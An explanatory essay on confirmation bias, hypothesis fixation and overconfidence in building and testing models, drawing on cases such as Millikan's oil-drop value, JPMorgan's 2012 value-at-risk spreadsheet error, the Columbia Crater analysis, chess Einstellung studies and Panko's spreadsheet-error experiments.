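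Shared equipment and assumptions can explain much of the delay. APS's *August, 1913* attributes Millikan's low value to a probable error in the viscosity of air. His method calculates a charge proportional to the viscosity to the power 3/2, so a viscosity 0.4% too low would make the charge about 0.6% too low, roughly the size of his error. Anyone who repeated the experiment with the same viscosity value would have got the same wrong answer, even without bias. Physicists also had good reason to trust Millikan. APS quotes a historian who notes that nobody improved on his precision for a decade.

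Wadlund's value is more suggestive, because he used a different method and still got a result very close to Millikan's. His value was below the modern one by more than four times his stated uncertainty. But one coincidence isn't enough to show that Wadlund stopped looking for errors when he reached the expected number, and a historian would need his notebooks to establish that.

Historians have Millikan's notebooks, and APS reports that he took data on many more drops than he published. His paper seriously misstated this by denying that the drops were "a selected group". The historian Allan Franklin reanalysed the omitted drops in 1981 and found that including them would have changed the value very little. Millikan's selection made his result look more precise than it was, but it did not cause the error that later physicists corrected.

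### When surprising results deserve more checks

The scientists in the laboratories Fugelsang studied could defend checking surprising results more than expected ones. Surprising results are more often wrong, and nobody has time to check everything equally. A model builder with one free hour could give the same reasons for spending it on the spreadsheet with the surprising result.

To see when the argument works, suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments with a theory that predicts the true answer in 800 of them. The procedure goes wrong in 10% of the experiments, each time giving the opposite of the true answer.

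| Result | Correct | Mistaken | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Surprising | 180 | 80 | 31% |

If the laboratory checks all 260 surprising results, it can correct 80 errors, whereas checking 260 of the 1,000 results at random would find only about 26. It is therefore reasonable here to check surprising results more closely, and the same reasoning justifies some of the behaviour of Mahoney's reviewers. A surprising result raises the chance that the procedure was faulty from 10% to 31%, so a reader may reasonably think less of the method after seeing it.

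But the 20 remaining mistakes all agree with the theory, so the laboratory will record it as right 820 times when it was right only 800 times. Every check was honest and the records contain far fewer errors than before, yet they are now biased towards the theory. If the laboratory uses them to decide how surprising the next result is, it counts its expectation twice.

The bias toward the theory is small here because the theory is good. If the theory were right only half the time, expected and surprising results would each have a 10% chance of being mistaken, so there would be no reason to check surprises more. A laboratory that did so anyway would, over 1,000 results, correct 50 mistakes, leave 50 and record 550 successes for the theory instead of 500. The habit therefore distorts the record most when the theory is least reliable, and scientists may not know at the time how reliable it is.

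The harm a mistake would do also matters. In the table, a check on a surprising result is about 11 times as likely to find an error as a check on an expected one. If wrongly believing an expected result would do more than 11 times as much harm as wrongly believing a surprising one, the laboratory should check the expected results first. This may well be true of a safety model whose expected answer is "safe". When checks take almost no time or money, as is often the case with automated tests, the laboratory has no reason to limit them.

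The argument justifies checking a surprising result more carefully, but not dismissing it unchecked. In the example, a surprising result still has a 69% chance of being correct, so a scientist who began 80% sure of the expected answer should now be only 31% sure of it, even allowing for a possible fault in the procedure. If she decides that the method was probably bad and stays 80% sure, she has given her prior too much weight. She also shouldn't rate weak evidence highly just because it agrees with her.

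MacCoun argues that some biased readings are defensible if people make the conditions explicit. After many false alarms, particle physicists adopted the rule that a signal counts as a discovery only if it is more than five standard deviations from what chance would produce, which happens by luck about once in 3.5 million tries. The rule is deliberately harder on surprises, but everyone knows it before the data arrive. A laboratory could also check a random tenth of its expected results. In the example, it would find about two mistakes in 74, enough to estimate roughly how many it was missing. Blind analysis, in which analysts look for errors without seeing the result, removes the temptation to treat expected and surprising results differently.

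### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012 the bank JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives that its Chief Investment Office traded from London. Early that year the office had adopted a new model for value at risk, which JPMorgan measured as the daily loss it expected a portfolio to exceed on only 5% of days. The new model halved the office's reported figure, from $132 million to $66 million.

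The bank's own investigation, the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), found that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying and pasting data between them by hand. One formula measured the relative change in a rate. The modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

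intended: (new − old) / [(new + old) / 2]

actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

The spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved every change it calculated this way. For a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, it would give a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force concluded that the mistake probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the value at risk, but it couldn't establish by how much. The new model also used a different method, so the mistake may explain only part of the fall.

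People at the bank had reasons to welcome a lower figure. The task force reports that the trader who asked for the new model thought the old one too conservative. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that the office's positions had pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit in January 2012, and that staff pressed for approval of the model that would end the breach. An internal email told senior executives to expect a reduction of about 44%. So the fall by half was roughly what people had expected, although a sudden halving of risk in an unchanged portfolio would normally call for an explanation.

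The bank's reviewers knew about the manual spreadsheets and did only limited testing against past losses. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried because of pressure from the office, and thought they may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws as a result. Staff found the formula error in May, after mounting losses prompted a closer look.

None of this shows that anyone entered the wrong formula on purpose. The task force described it as a departure from what the modeller intended and could not determine when it was introduced. The evidence of motive concerns the model's approval, and the task force was cautious even about that. Neither report establishes whether the reviewers would have found the mistake if it had doubled the reported risk. That seems likely, since the traders would have objected immediately, but hurried reviewers with poor data miss errors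 that overstate risk as well as errors that understate it.

### Crater and the last flight of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a model called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam could have penetrated the heat-resistant tiles. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, which would have exposed the aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. The engineers judged that the real damage would be less severe. Columbia broke up on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

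The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) gives the engineers' two reasons for discounting the prediction from Crater, the damage model. In tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted deeper holes than occurred. It also did not account for the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the surface. These were real technical arguments, and it is reasonable to discount a model's predictions somewhat when it has overestimated damage before.

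However, the piece of foam was hundreds of times larger than the projectiles that engineers had used to calibrate Crater. Nobody knew whether Crater still exaggerated at that size, so both its alarming prediction and the engineers' correction were unreliable. The engineers couldn't tell from Crater whether the tiles had survived. They needed more evidence, and some of them asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers did not obtain any.

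The engineers made a similar adjustment for the wing's leading edge, which was made of carbon panels instead of tiles. A model based on ice impacts suggested that debris striking at more than 15 degrees could break through. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that the panels could withstand foam at angles up to 21 degrees. Some of them were uneasy about the extrapolation, but nobody analyzed it further.

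The board concluded that the foam had broken a carbon panel, so Crater's prediction about the tiles, which the engineers rejected, was not a correct warning. Nobody knows how deep the damage to the tiles would have been if the foam had hit them. Taking the prediction seriously might still have saved the crew if it had led to photographs that revealed the hole.

Fugelsang and colleagues cite the board's findings as an example of confirmation bias. The board's report only partly supports this. It records that both adjustments reduced the predicted danger, but it doesn't show that the engineers made them because they wanted the shuttle to be safe. The engineers had less reason to hide a danger than the managers had to avoid a delay, and several engineers pressed for more information.

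The evidence of a double standard is stronger for the organisation. Foam had come off on most earlier flights with usable photographs, and because those shuttles had returned safely, managers treated it as a maintenance problem. The board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA's usual rule was to require proof that it was safe. Under the reversed rule, an uncertain model could never have justified an alarm, and its uncertainty did not weaken the belief that the shuttle would land safely.

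## Hypothesis fixation: staying with the first explanation

A person with hypothesis fixation reinterprets a whole series of bad results to fit the first explanation, whereas someone who wrongly excuses one bad result may still accept the next. GPnotebook's *Fixation on a hypothesis*, a note for doctors, adds that the person ignores competing hypotheses. Thorne and Ball took the term from a 1992 catalogue that compared human behaviour with the norms of probability, causation and logic.

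Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, define people as fixated when they fail to revise a wrong assessment over time despite having cues that could have led them to revise it. Under this definition, people can be fixated because they overlooked contrary evidence or because they misread it, but not if they never had access to any.

### Two testers and one faulty program

Suppose a program adds up a shop's monthly sales from a file with one sale on each line, but a bug makes it skip the last line. Anna, who wrote the program, compares its total with the one printed by the shop's till. This is a severe test, because the program will fail whenever the last line contains a sale. It fails, and Anna decides that the shop forgot to enter a sale. She explains the next failure the same way.

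Her colleague Ben tests the program only on files he typed himself, because they are tidy and he expects them to work. He ends every file with a blank line, so the program skips only that line and the total is right. Ben would suspect the program as soon as he saw a wrong total, but his tests never produce one.

Ben's choice of tests shows confirmation bias, and Anna's excuses show fixation. Ben would find the fault if someone gave him Anna's test, but Anna already has that test, and running it on more shops will only give her more failures to excuse. Nickerson uses "confirmation bias" broadly enough to cover both problems. That makes sense in a survey of reasoning errors, but a manager who wants to help them needs to know which problem each has.

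### A familiar method hides a simpler one

One reason people stay with a first idea is that it keeps them from noticing others. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jars. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, give an example with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the smallest jar twice:

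127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After several problems of this kind, Luchins asked people to measure 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The old method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. *Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reports that over 80% of people missed the shorter method. Luchins then set a problem that the old method could not solve, such as measuring 25 units with jars of 28, 76 and 3. The old method gives 42, but 28 − 3 gives 25. This time 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the old method.

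People who missed the shorter method in the earlier problem still got the right answer, so missing it did them little harm. The last problem is closer to fixation, because the old method plainly failed and most people still didn't find the other one.

Psychologists call this the set effect, or Einstellung effect. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, measured it in chess players, whose ratings measure their strength precisely. The players looked for the quickest checkmate in a position that contained a famous five-move sequence, the smothered mate, and a less familiar mate in three. In a second version, the researchers moved one piece so that only the three-move mate worked. The table shows how many players found the three-move mate. Strength is in standard deviations (200 rating points each) above the average player.

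| Players | Strength | Familiar mate also possible | Familiar mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | +5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | +4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | +3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | +2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | +1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | average | not tested | 0% |

International Masters did slightly worse with the familiar mate on the board than Class A players did without it. In the same comparison, Masters did about as well as Class B players. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar idea lowered experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win a game. The comparison between Candidate Masters and average players adds little, because both groups scored zero and the true loss could be larger than three standard deviations.

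The researchers then recorded experts' eye movements. Players who had found the smothered mate said they were looking for a shorter solution, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. When Bilalić and McLeod later told them that there had been a three-move mate, they were shocked, and one insisted that it must have been a different problem. The effect also persisted after its cause was gone. Players who had already seen the first position took 78 seconds to solve the second, while equally strong players who hadn't seen the first took 37.

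Bilalić and McLeod argue that the same mechanism underlies many other biases, including confirmation bias and doctors' misdiagnoses. This claim goes well beyond the chess results, and the earlier article by Bilalić and colleagues leaves it as a question for future research. The smothered mate was a real solution, so nothing on the board contradicted the players' first idea. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested players on positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it and gradually turned their attention elsewhere.

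People therefore seem to focus most on a familiar idea while it still appears to work. Anna's idea appears to work as long as she can explain away each failure.

### Explanations that outlive their evidence

People also keep an explanation because they have found their own reasons for it. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave students 25 pairs of suicide notes, one real and one fake, and asked them to pick the real note in each pair. They told some students that they had got 24 right and others that they had got only 10 right, then admitted that they had invented the scores. Even so, students given high scores still rated their own performance higher than students given low scores rated theirs. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

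A student told she had done well might have remembered that friends often confide in her. She still had that memory after the experimenters withdrew the score. It may even be a good reason to think she is perceptive, but she had looked only for reasons that fitted her score, while students with low scores had looked for reasons to think they were unperceptive. Since the experimenters assigned the scores at random, the two groups should have ended up with about the same opinion of themselves.

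Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross tested the role of explanations more directly in 1980. People read two case histories suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, or two suggesting that they make worse ones. Many still believed in the relationship after learning that the cases were fictitious, and the results suggested that this was partly because they had worked out a reason for it. Either conclusion is easy to explain, since a bold firefighter may save more people and a careful one may make fewer fatal mistakes.

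Something similar could happen to Anna. Suppose a colleague tells her that the Leeds shop has a forgetful new assistant, then realises he was thinking of another shop. By then Anna has remembered two untidy files from Leeds, and she may go on suspecting its records. She has only lost evidence for her idea and hasn't explained away evidence against it, so this isn't fixation yet. But her explanation no longer depends on her colleague's remark, so correcting it won't be enough to change her mind.

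### Fixation while a fault develops

Someone solving a chess problem can see all the information from the start, but pilots, anaesthetists and control-room operators get their evidence bit by bit while the situation changes, and have to act on provisional judgements. Woods and Cook point out that when people fixate, their first judgement usually fits the evidence available at the time. Some faults are especially misleading because the early signs strongly suggest a plausible wrong answer, while later and usually weaker signs suggest the right one.

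Woods and Cook mention the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an apparent case of fixation. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but a control-room light led the operators to think the valve had closed. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so they reduced the emergency supply. The hot pipe leading from the valve was a sign of the leak, but operators told the presidential commission that the pipe usually ran hot because of a small leak they already knew about. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve, and one operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it.

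In 1990 Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three patterns of fixation. In "this and nothing else", people hold on to one explanation or plan and may repeat the same action or check the same reading several times. In "everything but that", they jump between many explanations but never consider the right one. In "everything is O.K.", they discount signs that anything is wrong.

Anna's behaviour fits "this and nothing else". A programmer who blames the file, then the network, then the operating system, but never her own code, fits "everything but that". She keeps changing her explanation, so she doesn't have hypothesis fixation in Thorne and Ball's sense, but she still doesn't find the fault. A builder who dismisses every wrong total as a rounding difference fits "everything is O.K.".

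Investigators can easily see fixation where there was none. Woods and Cook warn that people who know how an incident ended overestimate what those involved could have known. After the accident at Three Mile Island, a hot pipe looked like an obvious clue, but the operators had seen it hot on ordinary days. People who react to every odd reading can also do badly, because they jump from one problem to another and never form a coherent picture. Operators therefore need some resistance to new evidence, and how much depends on how often their instruments give false alarms.

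### Three failures blamed on the data

Anna's first excuse is sensible. Suppose staff at one shop in ten forget to enter a sale in any given month, and before testing she puts the chance of a fault like this in her program at 2%. When the Leeds total comes out £40 too low, a missing sale is a more likely cause than a fault. She adds a line for £40 to the end of the file and runs the program again. The totals now agree, and she takes this as confirmation that a sale was missing.

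In fact, the program skipped the line she added and counted the £40 sale that had been last. Her repair would have worked whether the shop had left out a sale or the program had skipped one, so its success has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The Hull total is then £25 too low. Anna remembers Leeds and concludes that the shops are careless. The York total is £60 too low, although York's till writes the file itself and nobody there enters sales by hand. She decides the till must have lost a sale when it saved the file. She has now taken all three failures as evidence that the data are bad.

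Her original figures support the opposite conclusion. If the program works correctly and the shops make mistakes independently, each additional shop makes it ten times less likely that all the totals are low. But if the program skips the last line, every total will be low.

| Totals checked, all too low | Chance of this if the program is sound | Chance if it skips the last line | Probability that the program is faulty |
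|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 2% |
| Leeds | 10% | 100% | 17% |
| Leeds and Hull | 1% | 100% | 67% |
| Leeds, Hull and York | 0.1% | 100% | 95% |

Blaming the data was reasonable after Leeds, doubtful after Hull and unreasonable after York. Each excuse sounds as plausible as the last, so Anna doesn't notice that her explanation now requires three unrelated faults in the data.

She could object that the mistakes aren't independent. Perhaps head office gave every shop the same confusing form, in which case two low totals are hardly more surprising than one. This is a fair point, although it doesn't apply to York, where nobody uses a form. A tester can nearly always rescue an explanation by adding an assumption like this, so it matters whether she checks it. To check hers, Anna would have to look at the form.

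She could also test the program on a file with three sales of £10, £20 and £30. It would give £30 instead of £60, and she would find the fault in a minute. But like the chess players, she is looking at the wrong part of the problem, in her case the shops' files.

Doctors sometimes make the same kind of excuse. The Merck Manual's *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* gives the example of a doctor who has settled on pancreatitis when the patient has an ulcer. The doctor might dismiss normal test results by supposing that the pancreas is "burned out" or that the laboratory made a mistake. The manual advises doctors to keep looking for another diagnosis when results conflict with the first. The laboratory excuse, like Anna's first, could be true, and the doctor can check it by repeating the test.

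### First hypotheses in debugging

In an exploratory study, Vessey (1985) recorded 16 professional programmers thinking aloud as they debugged a program. She proposed that experts try to understand the whole program before they pursue a particular cause, while some novices follow one idea in depth too early. The sample was small, so this was a proposal for later research to test.

Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) had 20 developers write down their hypotheses while debugging. The developers came up with only about two for each defect, and those who had a correct one early were much more likely to succeed. In the same experiment, giving some developers a list of possible hypotheses made success about six times as likely, which suggests that the correlation is not only due to better developers guessing better. Telling developers where in the code the defect was did not help them.

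Those results suggest that many developers stay with a wrong idea because they can't think of a better one, which is different from refusing to give it up. Something similar seems to happen in medicine. A researcher interviewed in The Pathologist's *All in the Mind* reports that doctors who did not consider cancer at the start of a diagnostic exercise were much less likely to diagnose it at the end. These doctors may have misread later evidence to fit their first idea, or they may never have thought of cancer. Only the first is hypothesis fixation in Thorne and Ball's sense.

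None of these studies measured how often programmers explain away a series of failures as Anna did. To find out, researchers could give programmers a plausible but wrong first explanation, then show them a series of results that contradict it and record when they change their minds.

### Why a young theory may deserve protection

Some philosophers and historians of science have defended behaviour that looks like fixation. A theory makes predictions only together with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments, the starting conditions and the calculation. When a prediction fails, any of these assumptions may be wrong. People have had little time to check the assumptions behind a new theory, so its early failures are a poor guide to whether it is true.

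Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists normally treat a failed prediction as a puzzle to solve within their theory. In one of his examples, calculations based on Newton's theory of gravity gave only half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit slowly turns, and the discrepancy lasted about sixty years. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but most physicists kept it, and around 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics. In model-testing terms, the theory was valid, but physicists had implemented it wrongly. If they had dropped it at the first clear failure, they would have given up their best theory.

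Imre Lakatos went further in a 1970 essay. He imagined an astronomer who finds a planet off the course predicted by Newton's theory and blames the pull of another planet, too small to see. When a bigger telescope fails to find it, he blames a cloud of dust, and when a satellite finds no dust, he blames a magnetic field. He keeps Newton's theory throughout. Lakatos thought that scientists do protect the central claims of a theory by changing the assumptions around them, and that they are often right to do so.

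He proposed telling good rescues from bad ones by what they predict. A series of rescues is progressive if it leads to new predictions and at least some of them turn out to be true. It is degenerating if each change only accommodates a failure that has already happened.

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice tried to reconcile a planet's orbit with Newton's theory of gravity by proposing an unknown planet, and he was right only the first time. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, he calculated where the unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. When Mercury's orbit also did not match Newton's theory, he proposed another planet, which became known as Vulcan. Some astronomers reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

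Le Verrier wasn't fixated when he proposed Vulcan. The same idea, that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of a known one, had recently led to the discovery of Neptune, and it gave astronomers a place to look. The case for Vulcan weakened only as searches failed and its supporters had to explain why nobody could find it.

### When persistence becomes fixation

By Lakatos's standard, Anna's first excuse was good because it implied a prediction that could fail. A £40 sale would be missing from the file if the Leeds shop forgot to enter it, but would be on the last line if the program skipped it. She could have found out which had happened by comparing the file with the till receipts. Her persistence became fixation when she used the excuse again without making this comparison.

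The scientists in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* also blamed the method first when a result surprised them, but they often repeated the experiment, which could have shown that the method wasn't at fault. Anna seemed to test her excuse too when she added £40 to the file, but no result of that test could have shown the excuse was wrong. So when someone has checked an excuse, we also need to know what result would have made them give it up.

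An excuse for an unwelcome result should also be applied to welcome ones. Bilalić and McLeod retell Stephen Jay Gould's account of the French neurologist Paul Broca, who believed that larger brains meant greater intelligence. When he found that French brains were smaller than German ones, he attributed the difference to the Germans' larger bodies. He did not make the same correction when comparing women's smaller brains with men's. Correcting for body size was reasonable, but Broca did it only when he disliked the answer. If Anna really believes that the shops' files are unreliable, she should also doubt the months in which the program's total agreed with the till.

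Lakatos set no limit on how long someone may persist with a degenerating theory, because it might always recover. His critics complained that this gave scientists no advice about when to stop. He replied that people may keep working on such a theory as long as they admit its poor record, which requires keeping track of its failures. Charles Darwin, whom Bilalić and McLeod quote, made a note "without fail and at once" of any fact that went against his conclusions, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. If Anna had listed Leeds, Hull and York on one page with an excuse beside each, she might have noticed that every total was too low and that the program was the only thing all three had in common.

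Persistence is also easier to defend in a scientific community than in a single tester. While most astronomers kept Newton's theory, a few could try alternatives, so the community did not depend on any one person's judgement. Bilalić and colleagues note Kuhn's view that new theories usually come from people who are young or new to the field, and Woods and Cook report that a team usually needs someone with a fresh view to break out of a fixation. Anna works alone, and nobody else is looking for another explanation.

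Delay also does more harm in some cases than in others. Physicists could leave the Moon's orbit unexplained for sixty years without hurting anyone, while the operators at Three Mile Island had a few hours at most. Anna has time, but her test takes only a minute, so she has little reason not to run it.

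## Optimistic bias and overconfidence about one's own model

Anna could reasonably blame the Leeds shop for the first low total only because she had put the chance of a fault in her program at 2%. If 30% of programs like hers contain such a fault, the Leeds total raised the probability of a fault from 30% to 81%, and she should have suspected her own code at once.

She could have reached a figure as low as 2% in three ways. She might have an optimistic bias, meaning that she expects a good outcome whatever the evidence, perhaps because she wants the program to work. She might be overconfident, meaning that she trusts her programming more than her record justifies. Or she might have based the figure on how well the program handled the files she used while writing it. She had kept changing the program until it handled those files correctly, so it would do better on them than on new ones. Statisticians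 also call that difference optimism, but it doesn't depend on what anyone hopes.

Optimistic bias and overconfidence often occur together, but either can occur without the other. An analyst who is 99% sure that her firm will go bankrupt is overconfident about bad news if forecasts like hers come true 60% of the time. A colleague who gives his project a 50% chance of finishing on time, when only 25% of similar projects do, is optimistic even though he is unsure of the outcome.

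### A score on the data that shaped the model

Suppose that a formula with five coefficients captures everything that affects a shop's monthly sales, apart from random variation with a standard deviation (σ) of 100 units. An analyst has 50 months of figures and doesn't know which inputs matter. She chooses the coefficients by least squares, which makes the squared errors on those 50 months as small as possible. If her formula has p coefficients, includes the five that matter and uses n months of data, the average squared errors she should expect are

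on the months she used: σ² × (1 − p/n)

on new months with the same inputs: σ² × (1 + p/n)

The table gives the square roots of these averages, which are typical errors in units sold.

| Coefficients in the formula | Typical error on the 50 months used | Typical error on new months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 105 |
| 10 | 89 | 110 |
| 25 | 71 | 122 |

Each extra coefficient lets the formula follow random variation that won't recur, which improves its fit to past data but makes its predictions worse. With 25 coefficients the typical error appears to be 71, although even a perfect formula would have an error of 100. These numbers don't depend on whether the analyst wants a good fit. She makes a mistake only if she reports 71 as the error to expect next year.

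Choosing the best of many models has a similar effect, even when the analyst tests each model fairly. Boulesteix and Strobl measured this in 2009 with data from a colon cancer study and a prostate cancer study. They shuffled the diagnoses at random, so there was nothing to predict, then tried 124 variants of prediction methods and tested each on patients not used to fit it. A researcher who reported only the best variant would still have seemed to find a real pattern. Its error rate was typically 31% for the colon data, compared with about 35% for always guessing the more common diagnosis, and 41% for the prostate data, compared with about 49%.

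### Predicting one's own future

The classic evidence that people expect good outcomes is a 1980 study in which the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their chances of 42 events with their classmates'. On average, they thought they were more likely to own a home or like their first job, and less likely to develop a drinking problem or have a heart attack young. If everyone had judged correctly, the comparisons should have averaged zero.

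In a second study, Weinstein had some students list the factors that affected their own chances. Reading those lists made other students less optimistic but didn't eliminate their optimism. This suggests that people think of their own advantages and forget that others have advantages too. They could make this mistake even without wanting to feel safe.

People are also too optimistic about how soon they will finish their work, a mistake Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would complete their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date. Even when the students assumed everything would go as badly as it could, their predictions averaged only 49 days.

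People may underestimate how long a task will take because they plan its steps and ignore how long similar tasks took before. Wishes also seem to contribute. In a later study, Buehler and colleagues found that taxpayers who expected a refund predicted earlier filing dates than other taxpayers predicted, but the actual difference in filing dates was much smaller.

David Armor and Shelley Taylor, whose work Thorne and Ball drew on for their account of optimistic bias, asked why such optimism doesn't do people more harm. They argue that people are optimistic mainly when it does little harm and may help. People predict more favourably after committing to a plan than while choosing one, and when the result is distant or hard to measure. They are more cautious when they expect to be held accountable for a prediction or to learn the result soon. James Shepperd and colleagues found in 1996 that students'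 estimates of their exam marks fell just before they received the results, and ended up too low. Armor and Taylor add that optimistic predictions can lead people to work harder and do better than they otherwise would, though not as well as they predicted.

If this account is right, a builder would judge a model most realistically before deciding to build it and again shortly before an outside audit. The builder would be most optimistic in between, when they do most of the testing. Nobody seems to have checked this with people who build models.

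### How accurate people can look optimistic

Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that Weinstein's method can make people look optimistic when they are perfectly accurate. Suppose that 5% of people will get a certain disease and that everyone knows whether they are among them. The lucky 95% correctly answer that they have no chance, which is 100% below average. The other 5% have 20 times the average risk, but the highest answer on Weinstein's scale was five times the average, or 400% above it. The group's average answer is therefore

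0.95 × (−100%) + 0.05 × 400% = −75%

The group as a whole looks very optimistic, although nobody has made a mistake. A small sample makes this false impression worse, because it may not include anyone who will get the disease.

The same arithmetic makes people look pessimistic about rare good events, since most people correctly expect to miss them. Real optimism should make people look optimistic about these events. Two teams of psychologists had already found apparent pessimism about them, which supports Harris and Hahn. But Harris and Hahn's criticism doesn't apply to the students' predictions about their theses, because Buehler and colleagues compared each prediction with what happened.

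A similar argument followed over how people revise their beliefs. In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their risk of various misfortunes, told them the average risk, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their own estimate than when it was higher. Sharot's team counted a lower average as good news.

Punit Shah, Harris and colleagues objected in 2016 that this method can misclassify good news as bad. Suppose a woman thinks the average risk of a disease is 20% and hers is 10% because she exercises. She then learns the average is 15%. Researchers using the method would count this as bad news because 15% is above her own estimate, but it is below the average she had assumed. If exercise still helps her as much as she thought, she should lower her estimate to about 7%. The researchers would record that change as a refusal to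 accept bad news. Shah and colleagues also showed that simulated people who follow the rules of probability exactly, and so have no bias, can produce the pattern Sharot had found.

Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias remained after they corrected for this problem and others, and that it also appeared with good events. But in 2022 Jason Burton, Harris, Shah and Hahn found the same uneven updating for events that people considered neither good nor bad, which gave them nothing to be optimistic about. This is a serious problem for the method, although it doesn't show that people aren't optimistic.

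### Does wanting an outcome make it seem likelier?

The most direct test is to give people the same evidence and vary only what they want. In experiments that began in the 1950s, people guessed whether the next card from a pack would have a mark on it, and they predicted a marked card more often when one would win them money. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl (2007) reviewed this research and found a strong effect on such yes-or-no guesses, but little good evidence that wishes change people's estimates of probability.

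If half the cards in a deck are marked, either guess is equally likely to be right, so a player can choose the pleasant one without believing anything false. Someone who says their model will work may be doing the same, and might give a more sober answer if asked for a percentage.

Sports fans provide better evidence of sincere belief. Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2012) offered American football fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a single game. Fans predicting their favourite team's game were more optimistic than fans predicting a game between teams they didn't care about, even with $50 at stake. A wrong prediction would have lost them the prize, so they probably believed what they predicted. Wanting their team to win may have affected their predictions indirectly, though, by drawing their attention to its strengths.

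Psychologists have shown that wishes can affect predictions, but in fewer situations than the phrase "wishful thinking" suggests. An overly favourable forecast does not by itself show that the forecaster wanted it to be true.

### What spreadsheet builders think of their own work

In 1987 Polly Brown and John Gould asked nine experienced spreadsheet users at IBM to build three spreadsheets each. The nine had between one and five years' experience and found the tasks simpler than their usual work, according to Kruck and Sheetz in *Spreadsheet Accuracy Theory*. Yet all nine made at least one error, and 44% of their 27 spreadsheets contained errors. Some accounts give 63% instead because they also count omissions as errors, as Panko (2016) explains in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*.

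On average, they described themselves as "quite confident" that their spreadsheets were accurate. That was only the fourth point on a five-point scale, and it doesn't correspond to a specific error rate. Someone who had built three spreadsheets and got one wrong might also choose that rating.

Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, therefore asked 80 business students to give their estimates as percentages. The students, who had taken two courses involving spreadsheets, built a two-year income statement for a company, 35 of them working alone and 45 in groups of three. They then estimated the probability that their own spreadsheet contained an error and the percentage of other spreadsheets that did.

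| How they worked | Average estimate for their own spreadsheet | Average estimate for others who worked the same way | Spreadsheets with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 18% | 22% | 86% |
| In groups of three | 13% | 21% | 27% |

When Panko later showed one class the results and asked those who had worked alone to raise their hands if they thought they had got it right, well over half did.

The students who worked alone rated themselves four percentage points better than others, but they underestimated other people's errors by 64 points. Self-flattery can therefore explain very little of their mistake. They mainly didn't know how error-prone the task was. The groups of three were much closer to the truth because they made far fewer errors, not because they were more modest.

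Panko (2008) suggests in *Thinking is Bad* that one reason for this ignorance is that people underestimate how fast the chance of an error grows with the number of formulas. If each formula has a 5% chance of being wrong, many people guess that the whole spreadsheet has a 15% or 20% chance. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 40% with 10 formulas and 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) with 50. In a later experiment, mainly about warnings, Panko's students thought on average that they had a 12.5% chance of getting any one cell wrong. At that rate, they would have less than a 1% chance of getting all 42 cells of one of their tasks right, far below what they expected.

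People also remember the errors they fixed but can't count the ones they missed. Fixing an error improves a spreadsheet, but it is also evidence that the builder makes errors. Experience doesn't correct overconfidence unless people find out how well they did. Panko cites research in which expert bridge players, who study the result of every hand, judged their chances accurately, while blackjack dealers were no better than laypeople at judging blackjack.

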